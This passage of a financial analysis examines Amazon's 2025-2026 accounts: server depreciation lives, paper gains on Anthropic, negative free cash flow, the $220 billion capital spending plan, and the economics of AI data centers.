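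The first two changes raised profit without saving any cash. Amazon attributed the 2022 change to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs. It partly reversed course in 2025, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI.

The effect of the 2025 change grew during the year. According to Hudson Labs, the change added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter and $392 million in the third. The full-year total implies about $500 million in the fourth.

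### The dispute over AI chips

Critics argue that AI chips lose value faster than cloud companies' accounts assume. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that the big cloud companies shouldn't assume longer lives for their equipment when they are buying Nvidia chips, which have a product cycle of two to three years.

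A chip can become a poor investment long before it stops working. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one with the same electricity, customers will pay much less for an hour on the old chip, and a data center that is short of power could earn more by replacing it. The old chip might still run after six years, but nearly all its profit would have come in the first three years.

If the critics are right, today's profits are too high and later ones will be too low. For example, if Amazon buys a server for $300,000 and expects it to last six years, it charges $50,000 a year against profit. After three years, the server is still worth $150,000 in the accounts. If Amazon then decides that the server has only one useful year left, it must charge the whole $150,000 in that year. If it had expected the server to last four years from the start, it would have charged $75,000 a year.

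Amazon responds that demand for its older chips remains strong. Besides the higher prices for short-term capacity on older Trainium chips, Jassy said on the October call that the backlog for older Graviton processors had doubled from the previous quarter, even though Amazon had launched Graviton5, according to 鲍.

The Trainium prices are the more relevant evidence, because Graviton is a general-purpose processor and the dispute is about AI accelerators. Rapid obsolescence would lower prices, and these rose. But Amazon didn't say by how much, and AWS is short of capacity, which supports the price of any working chip. AWS opened Trainium2 to customers in December 2024, so even the oldest of those chips had been on the market for less than two years. Their prices can't show what a chip will earn in its fifth year, when newer chips may be plentiful.

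Long contracts better protect Amazon against chips becoming outdated, because a customer that has promised to pay for five years bears most of that risk, provided it can keep paying. In July, Jassy said servers break even in less than three years and their contracts last five years or more, according to VectorShift. A five-year contract covers the whole accounting life of a five-year server and all but the last year of a six-year server's.

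The critics' argument is therefore weaker for equipment that Amazon has rented out on long contracts than for capacity it sells on demand. Their concern is reasonable, since Amazon itself has shortened the useful lives it assumes for some equipment, but for the same reason the criticism applies less to Amazon than to a company that has only lengthened them.

### What one year less would do to the margin

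The servers and networking equipment Amazon had at the end of 2025 had cost $172.5 billion. Spreading that cost evenly over six years gives an expense of $7.2 billion a quarter, compared with $8.6 billion over five years and $10.8 billion over four. Shortening the period from six years to five therefore adds $1.4 billion a quarter, and shortening it from five to four adds another $2.2 billion.

Amazon has installed many more servers since then, so the next table also shows the effect of a third-quarter total of $250 billion, an illustrative figure. The AWS column assigns all the extra depreciation to AWS, although Amazon's stores use some of the equipment.

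| Original cost of equipment | Change in life | Extra depreciation per quarter | Amazon's margin (13.9% reported) | AWS's margin (38.7% reported) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $172.5 billion | Six years to five | $1.4 billion | 13.2% | 35.5% |
| $172.5 billion | Five years to four | $2.2 billion | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| $250 billion | Six years to five | $2.1 billion | 12.9% | 34.1% |
| $250 billion | Five years to four | $3.1 billion | 12.4% | 31.9% |

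Amazon's past changes to the useful life of its equipment suggest that this method is about right. The method gives a $3.8 billion difference in annual depreciation between five-year and six-year lives for the $113.2 billion of equipment Amazon had at the end of 2024. Amazon reported an effect of $3.2 billion for 2024, when the change covered only servers.

A real change could reduce profit more at first, because Amazon would have to spread the remaining value of its older servers over fewer years. But some of its equipment already has a five-year life, so a general move to five years would affect only the rest.

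In these examples, assuming shorter server lives would lower Amazon's margin by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, a large effect compared with the underlying improvement of 1.9 points over the year. But the same assumption would also lower the 2025 margin, so much of the improvement would remain. The dispute matters more for the years ahead, because the difference in depreciation grows with every server Amazon installs.

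### Operating income rose and net income fell

Depreciation reduces both operating income and net income, but investment gains affect only net income. Operating income rose by $10.7 billion from a year earlier while net income fell by $0.5 billion, which Amazon attributes mainly to the $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic in the 2025 quarter.

A similar gain in Amazon's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 was taxed at about 25%. At that rate, the 2025 gain added about $7.1 billion to net income. Without it, net income in the 2025 quarter would have been about $14.1 billion, and the 2026 figure would have been 47% higher than a year earlier instead of 2% lower.

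That 47% overstates the underlying growth, because the 2025 quarter also included the $4.3 billion of special charges for the FTC settlement and severance. Excluding those as well leaves growth of roughly 15% to 20%, depending on how much of the settlement was tax-deductible.

### Gains without a sale

These gains come from two accounting rules, one for shares in private companies and one for loans that can turn into shares. Amazon didn't sell any Anthropic shares to make them.

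Shares in private companies have no daily price, so Amazon leaves the value of those it owns unchanged until it sees a price for the same or similar shares. Suppose Amazon owns 1,000 shares in a private company that it bought for $10 each. If that company then sells new shares to other investors for $40 each, Amazon raises the value of its stake from $10,000 to $40,000 and reports a $30,000 gain, though it has received no cash. If the next investors pay only $25 a share, Amazon has to report a $15,000 loss.

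Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes. It estimates the notes' value every quarter but records any increase directly in shareholders' equity, outside net income. When some of the notes convert into shares, the accumulated gain on those notes moves into net income.

Both rules applied in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon raised the value of its private shares, mainly those in Anthropic, by $12.3 billion, and converting some of the notes added $4.5 billion. These amounts make up the $16.8 billion Anthropic gain that Amazon reported for the quarter. At the end of March, Amazon's remaining notes had another $36.3 billion of gains that had not yet been included in net income.

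The second quarter's gain was much larger. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, most of it from Anthropic, and its net income more than tripled to $62.6 billion.

| Quarter | Operating income, $ billion | Investment gains before tax, $ billion | Net income, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 30.3 |
| Q2 2026 | about 27.5 | 53.4, mostly Anthropic | 62.6 |
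| Q3 2026 | 28.1 | none highlighted | 20.7 |

Amazon didn't highlight any such gain in its third-quarter release, and the figures make a large one unlikely. At the 24% tax rate Amazon had in the first quarter, net income of $20.7 billion implies about $27.2 billion before tax, slightly less than operating income.

Net income therefore fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026, although operating income rose. Amazon's net income for the first nine months of the year was $113.6 billion. Nearly half came from these investment gains, assuming a 25% tax rate.

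The gains don't help pay for data centers unless Amazon sells the shares or borrows against them. Amazon subtracts them when it calculates operating cash flow, so they don't improve free cash flow. They reflect an increase in what other investors will pay for Anthropic, but that price can fall. If Anthropic completes its planned public offering, its shares will have a daily market price, and Amazon's net income will probably rise and fall with that price from quarter to quarter.

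## Free cash flow and the $220 billion spending plan

Unlike profit, free cash flow deducts everything Amazon has paid for its new equipment. The table shows how it fell to minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Purchases are net of sale proceeds and incentives.

| Twelve months to September 30, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating cash flow | 130.7 | 168.3 | +37.6 |
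| Net purchases of property and equipment | 115.9 | 210.7 | +94.8 |
| Free cash flow | 14.8 | −42.4 | −57.2 |

Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment rose 82%, far faster than its operating cash flow. For every extra dollar of operating cash flow, Amazon spent about $2.50 more on these purchases. If that spending had stayed at the previous year's level, free cash flow would have been about $52 billion.

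Amazon could not easily have kept that $52 billion, though. AWS is short of capacity, and some of the new data centers were already earning revenue by September. Spending less would eventually have slowed the growth of operating cash flow.

### Two years of decline

Amazon reported free cash flow of $47.7 billion for the twelve months to September 2024 and $38.2 billion for calendar 2024, according to its *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* (2026). It has fallen in every quarterly report since. The table uses the twelve-month figures from Amazon's releases. Where a release gives only the change in net purchases, the amount is operating cash flow minus free cash flow.

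| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Net purchases, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Purchases as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 | 77% |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 102.9 | 18.2 | 85% |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 | 89% |
| December 2025 | about 139 | about 128 | 11.2 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 | 99% |
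| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 | 105% |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |

Until early 2026, Amazon's cash from operations covered its purchases, with a little left over. Free cash flow declined gradually until June, then fell by $34.8 billion in a single quarter, more than in the previous five quarters combined.

The timing of Prime Day made that last drop look somewhat steeper. The twelve months to June 2026 included two Prime Days in most big countries, in July 2025 and June 2026, while the twelve months to September included only one. Because the 2026 event ended on June 26, Amazon also collected most of the shoppers' money in the second quarter and probably paid much of it to suppliers and independent sellers in the third.

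The cash figures fit this explanation. Operating cash flow was $12.9 billion higher than a year earlier in the second quarter, but only $6.9 billion higher in the third. The effect is still small compared with the increase in purchases, which rose $41.7 billion from a year earlier in the third quarter.

### The third quarter alone

Twelve-month free cash flow fell by $34.8 billion between June and September. The third quarter of 2025, which dropped out of the total, had free cash flow of about $1.3 billion, so the figure for the third quarter of 2026 must have been about minus $33.5 billion.

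The spending figure that management gave on the October call leads to the same answer. Operating cash flow was about $35.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and rose by $6.9 billion, to $42.4 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. (The twelve-month outflow is the same size by coincidence.) Amazon's capital expenditure in the quarter was $75.9 billion, 鲍 reported, which leaves free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion.

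The same method splits the twelve months into parts.

| Period | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Net purchases, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October to December 2025 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 71.4 | 96.3 | −24.9 |
| July to September 2026 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Twelve months | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Nearly 80% of the twelve-month outflow came in the last three months. The twelve-month total includes the holiday quarter, when Amazon collected $16 billion more than it spent. In the first nine months of 2026, free cash flow was about minus $58 billion, much worse than the published twelve-month figure.

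For comparison, Amazon started 2026 with $90.1 billion of cash, including cash it could use only for certain purposes, according to Amazon (2026).

### Why there are two spending figures

Reports of Amazon's third-quarter spending give either $77.3 billion or $75.9 billion. The higher figure is everything Amazon paid for property and equipment. The lower one subtracts about $1.4 billion that Amazon received from selling such assets and from incentives, including payments to encourage it to build in a particular place.

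金融界's *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026) calls the $75.9 billion "cash capital expenditure", the term management also uses for its spending plan. Amazon's twelve-month figures confirm that this amount is net. Net purchases were $41.7 billion higher in the twelve months to September than in the twelve months to June. Adding the $34.2 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), gives $75.9 billion.

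Amazon paid $131.8 billion for property and equipment in 2025, but its capital expenditure was about $128 billion after subtracting sale proceeds and incentives.

Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 is a net figure, so $75.9 billion is the amount that counts toward it. The $77.3 billion is the better starting point for estimating depreciation, because Amazon has to depreciate what it bought even if it sold other assets in the same quarter.

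### What free cash flow leaves out

The largest item left out of free cash flow is the $60 billion or more that Amazon invested in OpenAI and Anthropic over the same twelve months. Including it would raise the outflow from $42.4 billion to at least $102 billion.

Leaving out purchases of shares and other securities normally makes sense, because a company that puts spare cash into government bonds, for example, can sell them when it needs the money. But Amazon couldn't sell $60 billion of shares in two private companies nearly as easily. It also bought them alongside contracts that bring business to AWS, so they partly served the same purpose as a new data center. That makes $102 billion the more useful measure of how much cash Amazon's AI strategy has used so far.

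Free cash flow also excludes principal repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. If Amazon buys $50 million of servers outright, free cash flow falls by $50 million. If it gets them through a finance lease, only the interest reduces free cash flow, because the accounts treat the principal repayments as financing, as they would for a loan. Ordinary rent on a warehouse or office reduces free cash flow when Amazon pays it, because it comes out of operating cash flow.

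Free cash flow also excludes purchases that Amazon hasn't paid for yet. It would have been $9.9 billion lower in the first quarter of 2026 if Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment hadn't grown. Paying those bills reduces free cash flow in a later quarter instead.

Free cash flow also leaves out employees' pay in shares, which was larger than free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2025. Shareholders bear this cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company.

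### How the plan reached $220 billion

In October 2025, management expected to spend about $125 billion that year and more in 2026, according to MarketBeat. Amazon spent about $128 billion in 2025.

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced a plan to spend about $200 billion during the year, 56% more than in 2025. Jassy said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, for both AI and core services, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* (2026). In the same announcement, Amazon (2026) named chips, robotics and satellites as other reasons for the spending.

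On July 30, Jassy raised the spending plan to about $220 billion. In October, Amazon reportedly kept it there and said spending would increase significantly in 2027, without giving an amount.

| Date | What Amazon planned to spend | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $125 billion in 2025, and more in 2026 | |
| February 2026 | About $200 billion in 2026 | Demand for AI and core cloud services, and projects in chips, robotics and satellites |
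| July 2026 | About $220 billion in 2026 | Higher memory prices |
| October 2026 | About $220 billion in 2026, and significantly more in 2027 | |

### What higher memory prices do to the plan

Memory chips hold the data a processor is working on. AI servers need a lot of them because a large model has to stay in memory while it runs. Jassy said the cost of these chips was the main reason for the July increase, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (2026). Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026) also attributes the extra $20 billion to memory prices.

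If memory prices account for the whole increase, Amazon is paying $220 billion for what it had expected to buy for $200 billion. In that case, the July revision isn't evidence of higher demand for AWS, although both appeared in the same results. At the prices Amazon had expected, 2026 spending would be about 56% higher than in 2025, rather than more than 70%.

The rise in prices must also have been steep. Amazon had already spent $96.3 billion by the end of June, which left $103.7 billion under the old plan and $123.7 billion under the new one. If the entire increase applied to the second half of the year, planned spending for those six months rose by 19%. The table shows how much memory prices would have to exceed Amazon's earlier assumptions to explain that increase, depending on how much of the original budget was for memory. The shares are illustrative because Amazon hasn't published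 its memory costs.

| Memory's share of the planned second-half spending | Original memory budget | Price increase needed to add $20 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | $10.4 billion | 193% |
| 20% | $20.7 billion | 96% |
| 30% | $31.1 billion | 64% |

The extra $20 billion reduces profit later, as Amazon depreciates it. Over five years, depreciation would add $1 billion to costs each quarter, or about 0.5% of third-quarter sales. Because the servers cost more than originally planned but provide no more computing capacity, AWS has to charge more for them in new contracts or accept a lower margin.

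A further rise in memory prices could increase the 2027 budget without adding capacity. Amazon lists memory chips among the supply risks to its forecasts, according to StatementDog.

### What the money buys

Amazon has given only a rough split of the $220 billion, with most of it going to AWS. The first-quarter accounts allow a better estimate. AWS's property and equipment grew by $33 billion after $7.3 billion of depreciation, so AWS must have added about $40 billion of new assets. Amazon as a whole added about $53 billion, counting $43.2 billion of capital expenditure and the $9.9 billion increase in unpaid bills. On these figures, AWS received about three-quarters of Amazon's new assets.

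If AWS's share were the same for the full year, it would get about $165 billion and everything else about $55 billion. One quarter may not be typical of the year, and leases could affect the figures, so the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

AWS's share of the spending goes into buildings and the equipment inside them. Amazon can adjust its server purchases much faster than its construction because it buys servers only a few months before using them. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," Jassy said of servers in July, according to StatementDog.

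This gives Amazon some protection if demand weakens, but less than the remark suggests. Amazon can cancel server orders meant for future customers, but it has much less freedom to cancel those it needs to deliver AWS's $578 billion backlog, unless the customers who signed those contracts can't pay. Canceling servers also wouldn't recover the money already spent on unfinished data centers, which earn nothing while empty.

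The plan also includes spending on warehouses and robots. Amazon is fitting existing warehouses with its latest machines, including the robotic arms Cardinal and Sparrow, which handle packages and individual products. The robots pay for themselves by lowering the cost of each order, while a new AI data center brings in new revenue.

The plan also pays for Amazon's satellite internet service, Leo. MarketBeat reported that Leo had more than 250 satellites in orbit at the time of the first-quarter results, and it had close to 400 by the end of July. Amazon told shareholders that it would launch a few thousand more over the coming years. It promises customers uploads six to eight times better than they can get now, and downloads twice as good, at a lower price. Delta Air Lines and NASA have agreed to use the service.

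Some of Leo's cost still counts against operating cash flow instead of capital expenditure. Amazon will start recording part of that cost as an asset in early 2027, which will move that part into capital expenditure.

If a group of satellites costs $1 billion to build and launch, the present treatment reduces operating cash flow by $1 billion. The new one leaves operating cash flow unchanged and adds $1 billion to capital expenditure. Free cash flow is the same in both cases. The accounting change could therefore explain part of the increase in capital expenditure Amazon expects in 2027, and it would also make operating cash flow look better.

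### The fourth quarter doesn't seem to fit

Amazon spent $172.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $48 billion of the $220 billion it planned for the year. Spending that amount in the fourth quarter would be a 37% drop from the third quarter.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure in 2025, $ billion | Capital expenditure in 2026, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 24.3 | 43.2 | 78% |
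| Second | 31.4 | 53.1 | 69% |
| Third | 34.2 | 75.9 | 122% |
| Fourth | 38.5 | about 48, if the plan holds | 24% |

A real cut of that size is hard to believe, because management says AWS can't meet demand in 2026 or 2027 and expects Amazon to spend more next year. Spending would have to fall by $28 billion in one quarter and then recover to an average of well over $55 billion a quarter in 2027.

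Amazon may exceed its plan, as it did in 2025. Through September of that year it had spent $89.9 billion of an expected $125 billion, which left $35.1 billion for the fourth quarter. It spent $38.5 billion that quarter and finished the year nearly 3% over plan. Exceeding the 2026 plan by the same percentage would add $6 billion and bring fourth-quarter spending to about $54 billion. Most of the drop would still be unexplained.

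The timing of payments is a better explanation. Amazon counts equipment as capital expenditure when it pays for it, which can be a quarter or more after delivery. Some of the $75.9 billion may have gone to bills for equipment that arrived in the spring, including part of the $9.9 billion that built up in the first quarter. Amazon may also have paid early for some scarce parts. In either case, third-quarter spending would overstate the normal pace.

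Half-year totals support this. Amazon spent $55.7 billion in the first half of 2025, $72.7 billion in the second half and $96.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The plan implies $123.7 billion for the second half of 2026. Spending grew 31% and then 32% from one half to the next, and would grow another 28% under the plan, with no sign of a sudden cut. On this view, the third quarter is the unusual one, because spending rose by $22.8 billion after rising by $9.9 billion in the second.

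Amazon also repeated its $220 billion forecast on October 29, when it knew its third-quarter spending and was almost a month into the fourth quarter. If it had expected to spend another $76 billion by the end of the year, the total would have been $248 billion, and it would have had little reason to repeat the forecast.

Amazon's quarterly filings show changes in how much it owes for equipment it has already received. A large fall during the third quarter would mean that Amazon was paying for equipment it had received earlier. If the amount rose, Amazon received even more equipment than it paid for, and $48 billion for the fourth quarter would look much too low.

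Payments can also be delayed into the next year. If $10 billion of servers arrive in December and Amazon pays for them in February, the spending counts toward 2027. Amazon could then stay within its $220 billion while installing equipment as fast as before, but it would begin 2027 with a large bill.

### What this means for free cash flow

The next table shows how strongly free cash flow for 2026 depends on the fourth quarter. The figures are based on an assumed 20% rise in fourth-quarter operating cash flow from a year earlier, close to the third quarter's growth of 19%.

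| Fourth-quarter spending | Total for 2026 | Free cash flow, fourth quarter | Free cash flow, all of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As planned, $48 billion | $220 billion | about +$18 billion | about −$41 billion |
| Nearly 3% over the annual plan, $54 billion | $226 billion | about +$12 billion | about −$47 billion |
| Same as the third quarter, $76 billion | $248 billion | about −$11 billion | about −$69 billion |

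If Amazon keeps to its plan, free cash flow will turn positive in the fourth quarter. That would be weak evidence that the long decline had ended, because the holiday quarter always brings in a lot of cash. The twelve-month figure would barely change, since an $18 billion inflow would replace the $16 billion from a year earlier.

Free cash flow is likely to stay negative in 2027, because Amazon expects to spend significantly more than the $220 billion planned for 2026. In this example, operating cash flow for 2026 is about $179 billion. If it grew another 29% in 2027, as it did over the past year, it would reach $231 billion, about $11 billion more than the 2026 spending plan. But if capital expenditure rose 20%, to $264 billion, the outflow would be about $33 billion, which Amazon would have to cover by borrowing or by drawing on its cash and investments.

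## Whether the spending will pay for itself

Amazon argues that customers will still want AI computing after the construction boom ends, that new capacity earns money soon after it is installed, and that AI services will become about as profitable as older cloud services. It also argues that the equipment will keep earning after it has paid for itself, and that the company can finance the spending until then. *Amazon Q2 2026*, a commentary by the research firm Futurum Group, calls the plan a "strategic bet" that long-term growth will outweigh today's spending.

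### The figures Jassy gave in July

On the July call, Jassy described buildings and servers as separate investments. The table uses the transcript published by StatementDog.

| | Data center buildings | Servers and networking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| When Amazon starts paying | Two years before servers go in | Usually a few months before use |
| Time to break even | No separate figure | A little less than three years on average |
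| Useful life | More than 30 years | At least five to six years |
| Customer contracts | No separate figure | At least five years for most AI capacity |

If servers break even in three years and last five or six, they bring in cash for another two or three. Amazon can then put new servers in the same building. Jassy expects each building to hold at least five or six generations of equipment, and the later ones to earn more because Amazon won't have to pay for the building again.

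Jassy didn't say how the $220 billion planned for 2026 divides between buildings and chips, or exactly what "breakeven" includes. In October he reportedly said the payback period was still getting shorter, but he gave no new figure.

### One data center over thirty years

A hypothetical data center shows what these figures imply. The building costs $1 billion, and Amazon pays half in each of the two years before it opens. The servers cost $3 billion and last five years.

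Customers pay $1.7 billion a year. Electricity, staff and other running costs are $0.7 billion, or 41% of sales, about the same as the estimated share for AWS as a whole. That leaves $1 billion a year, so the servers break even in three years, slightly later than Jassy's average. For simplicity, this example assumes constant prices and costs, and no tax or interest.

| Period | Spending, $ billion | Cash from customers after running costs, $ billion | Total so far, $ billion |
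|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two years before opening | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Opening, first servers | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Years 4 and 5 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Years 6 to 10, second set of servers | 3 | 5 | +3 |
| Years 11 to 30, four more sets | 12 | 20 | +11 |

The servers break even after three years, but the data center takes four years from opening, or six from the first payment for the building. The first set of servers leaves a surplus of $1 billion after the cost of the building, and each later set leaves $2 billion. So $10 billion of the $11 billion surplus comes after a five-year contract signed at the opening ends.

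The timing matters too, because money that arrives in 25 years is worth less than money today. One way to account for this is the internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate at which a project would just break even if Amazon borrowed all the money for it. For this data center it is about 13% over 30 years, or about 7% if the site closed after five years and the building were worthless.

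### Lower prices and shorter-lived chips

The next table shows the surplus from the first set of servers, after paying for the building, at different prices and server lifetimes. Running costs stay at $0.7 billion a year.

| Price customers pay | Servers earn for four years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As in the example | $0 | +$1.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| 10% lower | −$0.7 billion | +$0.2 billion | +$1.0 billion |
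| 20% lower | −$1.4 billion | −$0.7 billion | $0 |
| 30% lower | −$2.0 billion | −$1.6 billion | −$1.1 billion |

A 10% price cut reduces the cash left each year by 17%, because running costs stay the same. If the cut lasted all 30 years, the total surplus would fall from $11 billion to $5.9 billion and the yearly return from about 13% to 7%. With a 20% cut, the surplus would be $0.8 billion.

The lifetime in this table is how long customers keep paying for a server, which may differ from the life Amazon assumes in its accounts. If newer chips make the servers unprofitable after four years, the first set earns barely enough to cover its own cost and the building's. Sceptics can therefore accept Jassy's figures and still argue that the margin for error is small.

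Amazon's best protection is its long contracts, which leave most of this risk with the customer for the first five years. Jassy also said AWS had often managed to break even on servers sooner and use them longer. If servers took two and a half years to break even instead of three, the first set's surplus would double to $2 billion.

These arguments are fairly convincing for servers under contract. They are not very convincing for the building, because Amazon will have to find new customers for it, or renew old contracts, about five times over its life.

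### Whether demand will last

The backlog does show that demand extends beyond the current year. Its contracts had an average of 6.1 years left in September, and customers had reserved much of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. Jassy said in July that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

But 6.1 years is only about a fifth of a building's expected life, and a large part of the backlog comes from two AI developers. Jassy expects most of the later demand to come from companies' everyday software. That demand is harder to predict than demand from customers who have already signed.

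The construction boom has no clear end date. In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked whether Amazon could start to slow its spending on buildings in 2027. Jassy cited strong demand in reply. According to Millward, by October Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, which run to late 2028 or early 2029. Buildings that open then would need customers until nearly 2060.

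Jassy cited AWS as a precedent. Amazon also built its early cloud data centers ahead of demand, and they became very profitable. But he acknowledged that demand grew more gradually then. Amazon could therefore learn from early customers before spending much, whereas it is now building many large sites at once.

Amazon can also respond to weak demand by buying fewer servers or using some of the space for ordinary cloud services, which should keep a building from becoming worthless. But a site designed for AI may have more power and cooling than ordinary servers need, and customers for ordinary cloud services may not pay enough to cover the site's cost. In the example, leaving a fifth of the servers idle would do almost as much damage as a 20% price cut, because it would save only some electricity.

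### How soon new capacity earns money

There is better evidence that new servers start earning quickly. AWS's sales have risen as it has added capacity. Microsoft has no reason to support Amazon's argument, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that new processors earned revenue almost immediately after engineers made them available, according to nikhs.

However, "almost immediately" is measured from when the servers are ready, not from when Amazon first pays for the site. Construction or power supply problems can lengthen the time between the two. A year's delay to the building in the example would cost about $50 million in interest at 5%, plus the profit Amazon would have earned that year.

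A delay would cost much more if the servers had already arrived. Amazon would have $4 billion tied up in the site, and the chips would age without earning anything. If newer chips still made them obsolete on the original date, Amazon would lose one of their five earning years, worth $1 billion. Amazon greatly reduces this risk by waiting to buy the servers until a few months before it needs them.

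### Whether AI margins will catch up

In July, Jassy said that AI margins were slightly ahead of where AWS's core services had been at the same stage. In October, he said they were "well ahead", despite expensive memory and rising depreciation.

Amazon hasn't published either set of margins, so outsiders can't check this comparison. It first reported AWS's profits in 2015, nine years after the service launched. AI services also still earn lower margins than core services, which AWS has had 20 years to make more efficient, and a stronger start doesn't guarantee that the AI services will catch up.

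AWS's overall results are more encouraging, because its margin has held up while AI sales and depreciation have grown quickly. The Information, a technology news site, called the increase in the second quarter "an accomplishment". But AI accounted for only about 15% of AWS's sales in that quarter, so the results mostly reflect older services.

The payback time also gives a rough idea of how profitable a server can be. In the example, a server takes three years to pay back and lasts five, so depreciation takes three-fifths of the cash left after running costs, and the other two-fifths is operating income. The table applies this calculation to different payback times and running costs. It leaves out the building, which would take about another two percentage points.

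| Running costs as a share of sales | Pays back in 3 years, lasts 5 | Pays back in 3 years, lasts 6 | Pays back in 2 years, lasts 5 | Pays back in 2 years, lasts 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 41%, as for AWS overall | 24% | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| 25% | 30% | 38% | 45% | 50% |

AWS's operating margin was 38.7% in the third quarter. To match that with AWS's average running costs, AI servers would need to earn back their cost in about two years and last six. A three-year payback could be enough if AI services had much lower running costs, which is possible because a few large customers need less sales and support work than thousands of small ones.

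The calculation is only a guide, because Jassy's payback figure is an average for all servers and he may count costs differently. But it suggests that a shorter payback is important to the claim that AI margins will catch up.

If they don't, AWS's margin will fall as AI becomes a larger part of its business. Suppose AI services earn 24% and core services about 40%, which is consistent with AWS's second-quarter margin excluding the gain on energy contracts. If AI grew from 15% to 40% of sales, AWS's margin would fall from about 38% to 34%. AWS could still earn far more profit in total, but it would need much more equipment to do so.

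### Owning capacity instead of renting it

Jassy also argues that AWS has lower costs because it owns or has long leases on most of its data centers. Other cloud providers get some of their capacity from "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out data centers full of AI chips. Jassy said this was "about 3,500 basis points worse in operating margin" (35 percentage points) than a long-term data center lease, Millward reported.

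If AWS makes $38.70 of operating income on $100 of sales from its own servers, it would make only $3.70 on the same sales from a neocloud's servers, a margin 35 percentage points lower. Renting a fifth of its capacity this way would reduce AWS's overall margin by seven points, to about 32%.

The difference is plausible because the neocloud has to charge enough to cover its chips and borrowing and still make a profit. AWS can also use its own, cheaper chips in its data centers. But Jassy was criticizing rivals' strategy and didn't publish the calculation. An AI service with a 24% margin would lose money if its margin fell by the same 35 points.

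Operating margin also doesn't reflect an advantage of renting. A provider that rents finished capacity doesn't have to invest $4 billion before it can serve its first customer. If the rental contract is short, it can also give the capacity back when demand falls. A rival may accept a poor margin for a few years to serve a customer it would otherwise have to turn away.

Amazon's approach is better if its data centers stay full for many years, so its cost advantage is partly a reward for taking more risk. A long lease falls in between, because Amazon doesn't pay for the building up front but still owes the rent if customers leave.

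### Why fast growth keeps cash flow negative

Sceptical investors point out that cash keeps flowing out even though AWS has been adding profitable capacity for years. Management replies that the growth itself causes the outflow. According to MarketBeat's summary of the April call, capital spending grows faster than revenue and puts pressure on free cash flow in the early years.

Suppose a company opens 10 such data centers in its first year and 40% more each year after that, so it opens 14, 20, 27 and then 38. In the fifth year, its 109 data centers bring in $109 billion after running costs. But it spends $114 billion on servers for that year's new sites and about $65 billion on buildings for sites that will open in the next two years. Its free cash flow is about minus $70 billion, although every data center is earning what the company expected.

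If the company then kept opening 38 sites a year, its free cash flow would turn positive in the eighth year, because cash from the older sites would by then cover the cost of new sites and replacement servers.

A company that keeps repeating the same kind of project will have negative free cash flow for as long as its investment grows faster than the project's internal rate of return, which is about 13% a year for these data centers. AWS is forecast to grow much faster than that, by more than 40%, although it also has cash from older services to help pay for the expansion.

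Negative free cash flow is weak evidence that the investment is failing, because a good investment and a poor one can both produce a large outflow while the company is growing this fast. But sceptics can argue that this also makes a poor investment hard to detect, since management can keep promising that the cash will come later. Jassy told analysts in July that revenue growth would outpace the growth in capital spending "at some point", without naming a year.

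Profit relative to investment is a better test in the meantime. AWS's operating income in the first quarter of 2026 was about $14 billion, or $57 billion at an annual rate. Its property and equipment averaged $206 billion during the quarter, based on figures reported by Fortune. That is an annual return of about 27% before tax, though much of the income came from older, more profitable services.

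The return on recent spending appears lower. AWS's annualized operating income rose by about $25 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or by $22 billion if AWS bore $0.75 billion of the 2025 severance. If AWS received three-quarters of Amazon's net capital expenditure over those twelve months, its property and equipment grew by roughly $125 billion after depreciation. The added income would be 18% to 20% of that growth.

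These estimates leave out leased buildings and can't separate AI from core services. They also include unfinished sites that don't earn anything yet, which makes the return look lower. A return near 20% would comfortably justify the spending if it lasted. But depreciation on the newest equipment has only begun, and AWS earned this income while computing capacity was scarce.

### What happens when the shortage ends

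Jassy said in October that AWS's long-term returns don't depend on computing being scarce. By his account, customers stay because their data and other software are already on AWS, and AWS's own chips and buildings keep costs down. Both advantages should still help when computing is plentiful.

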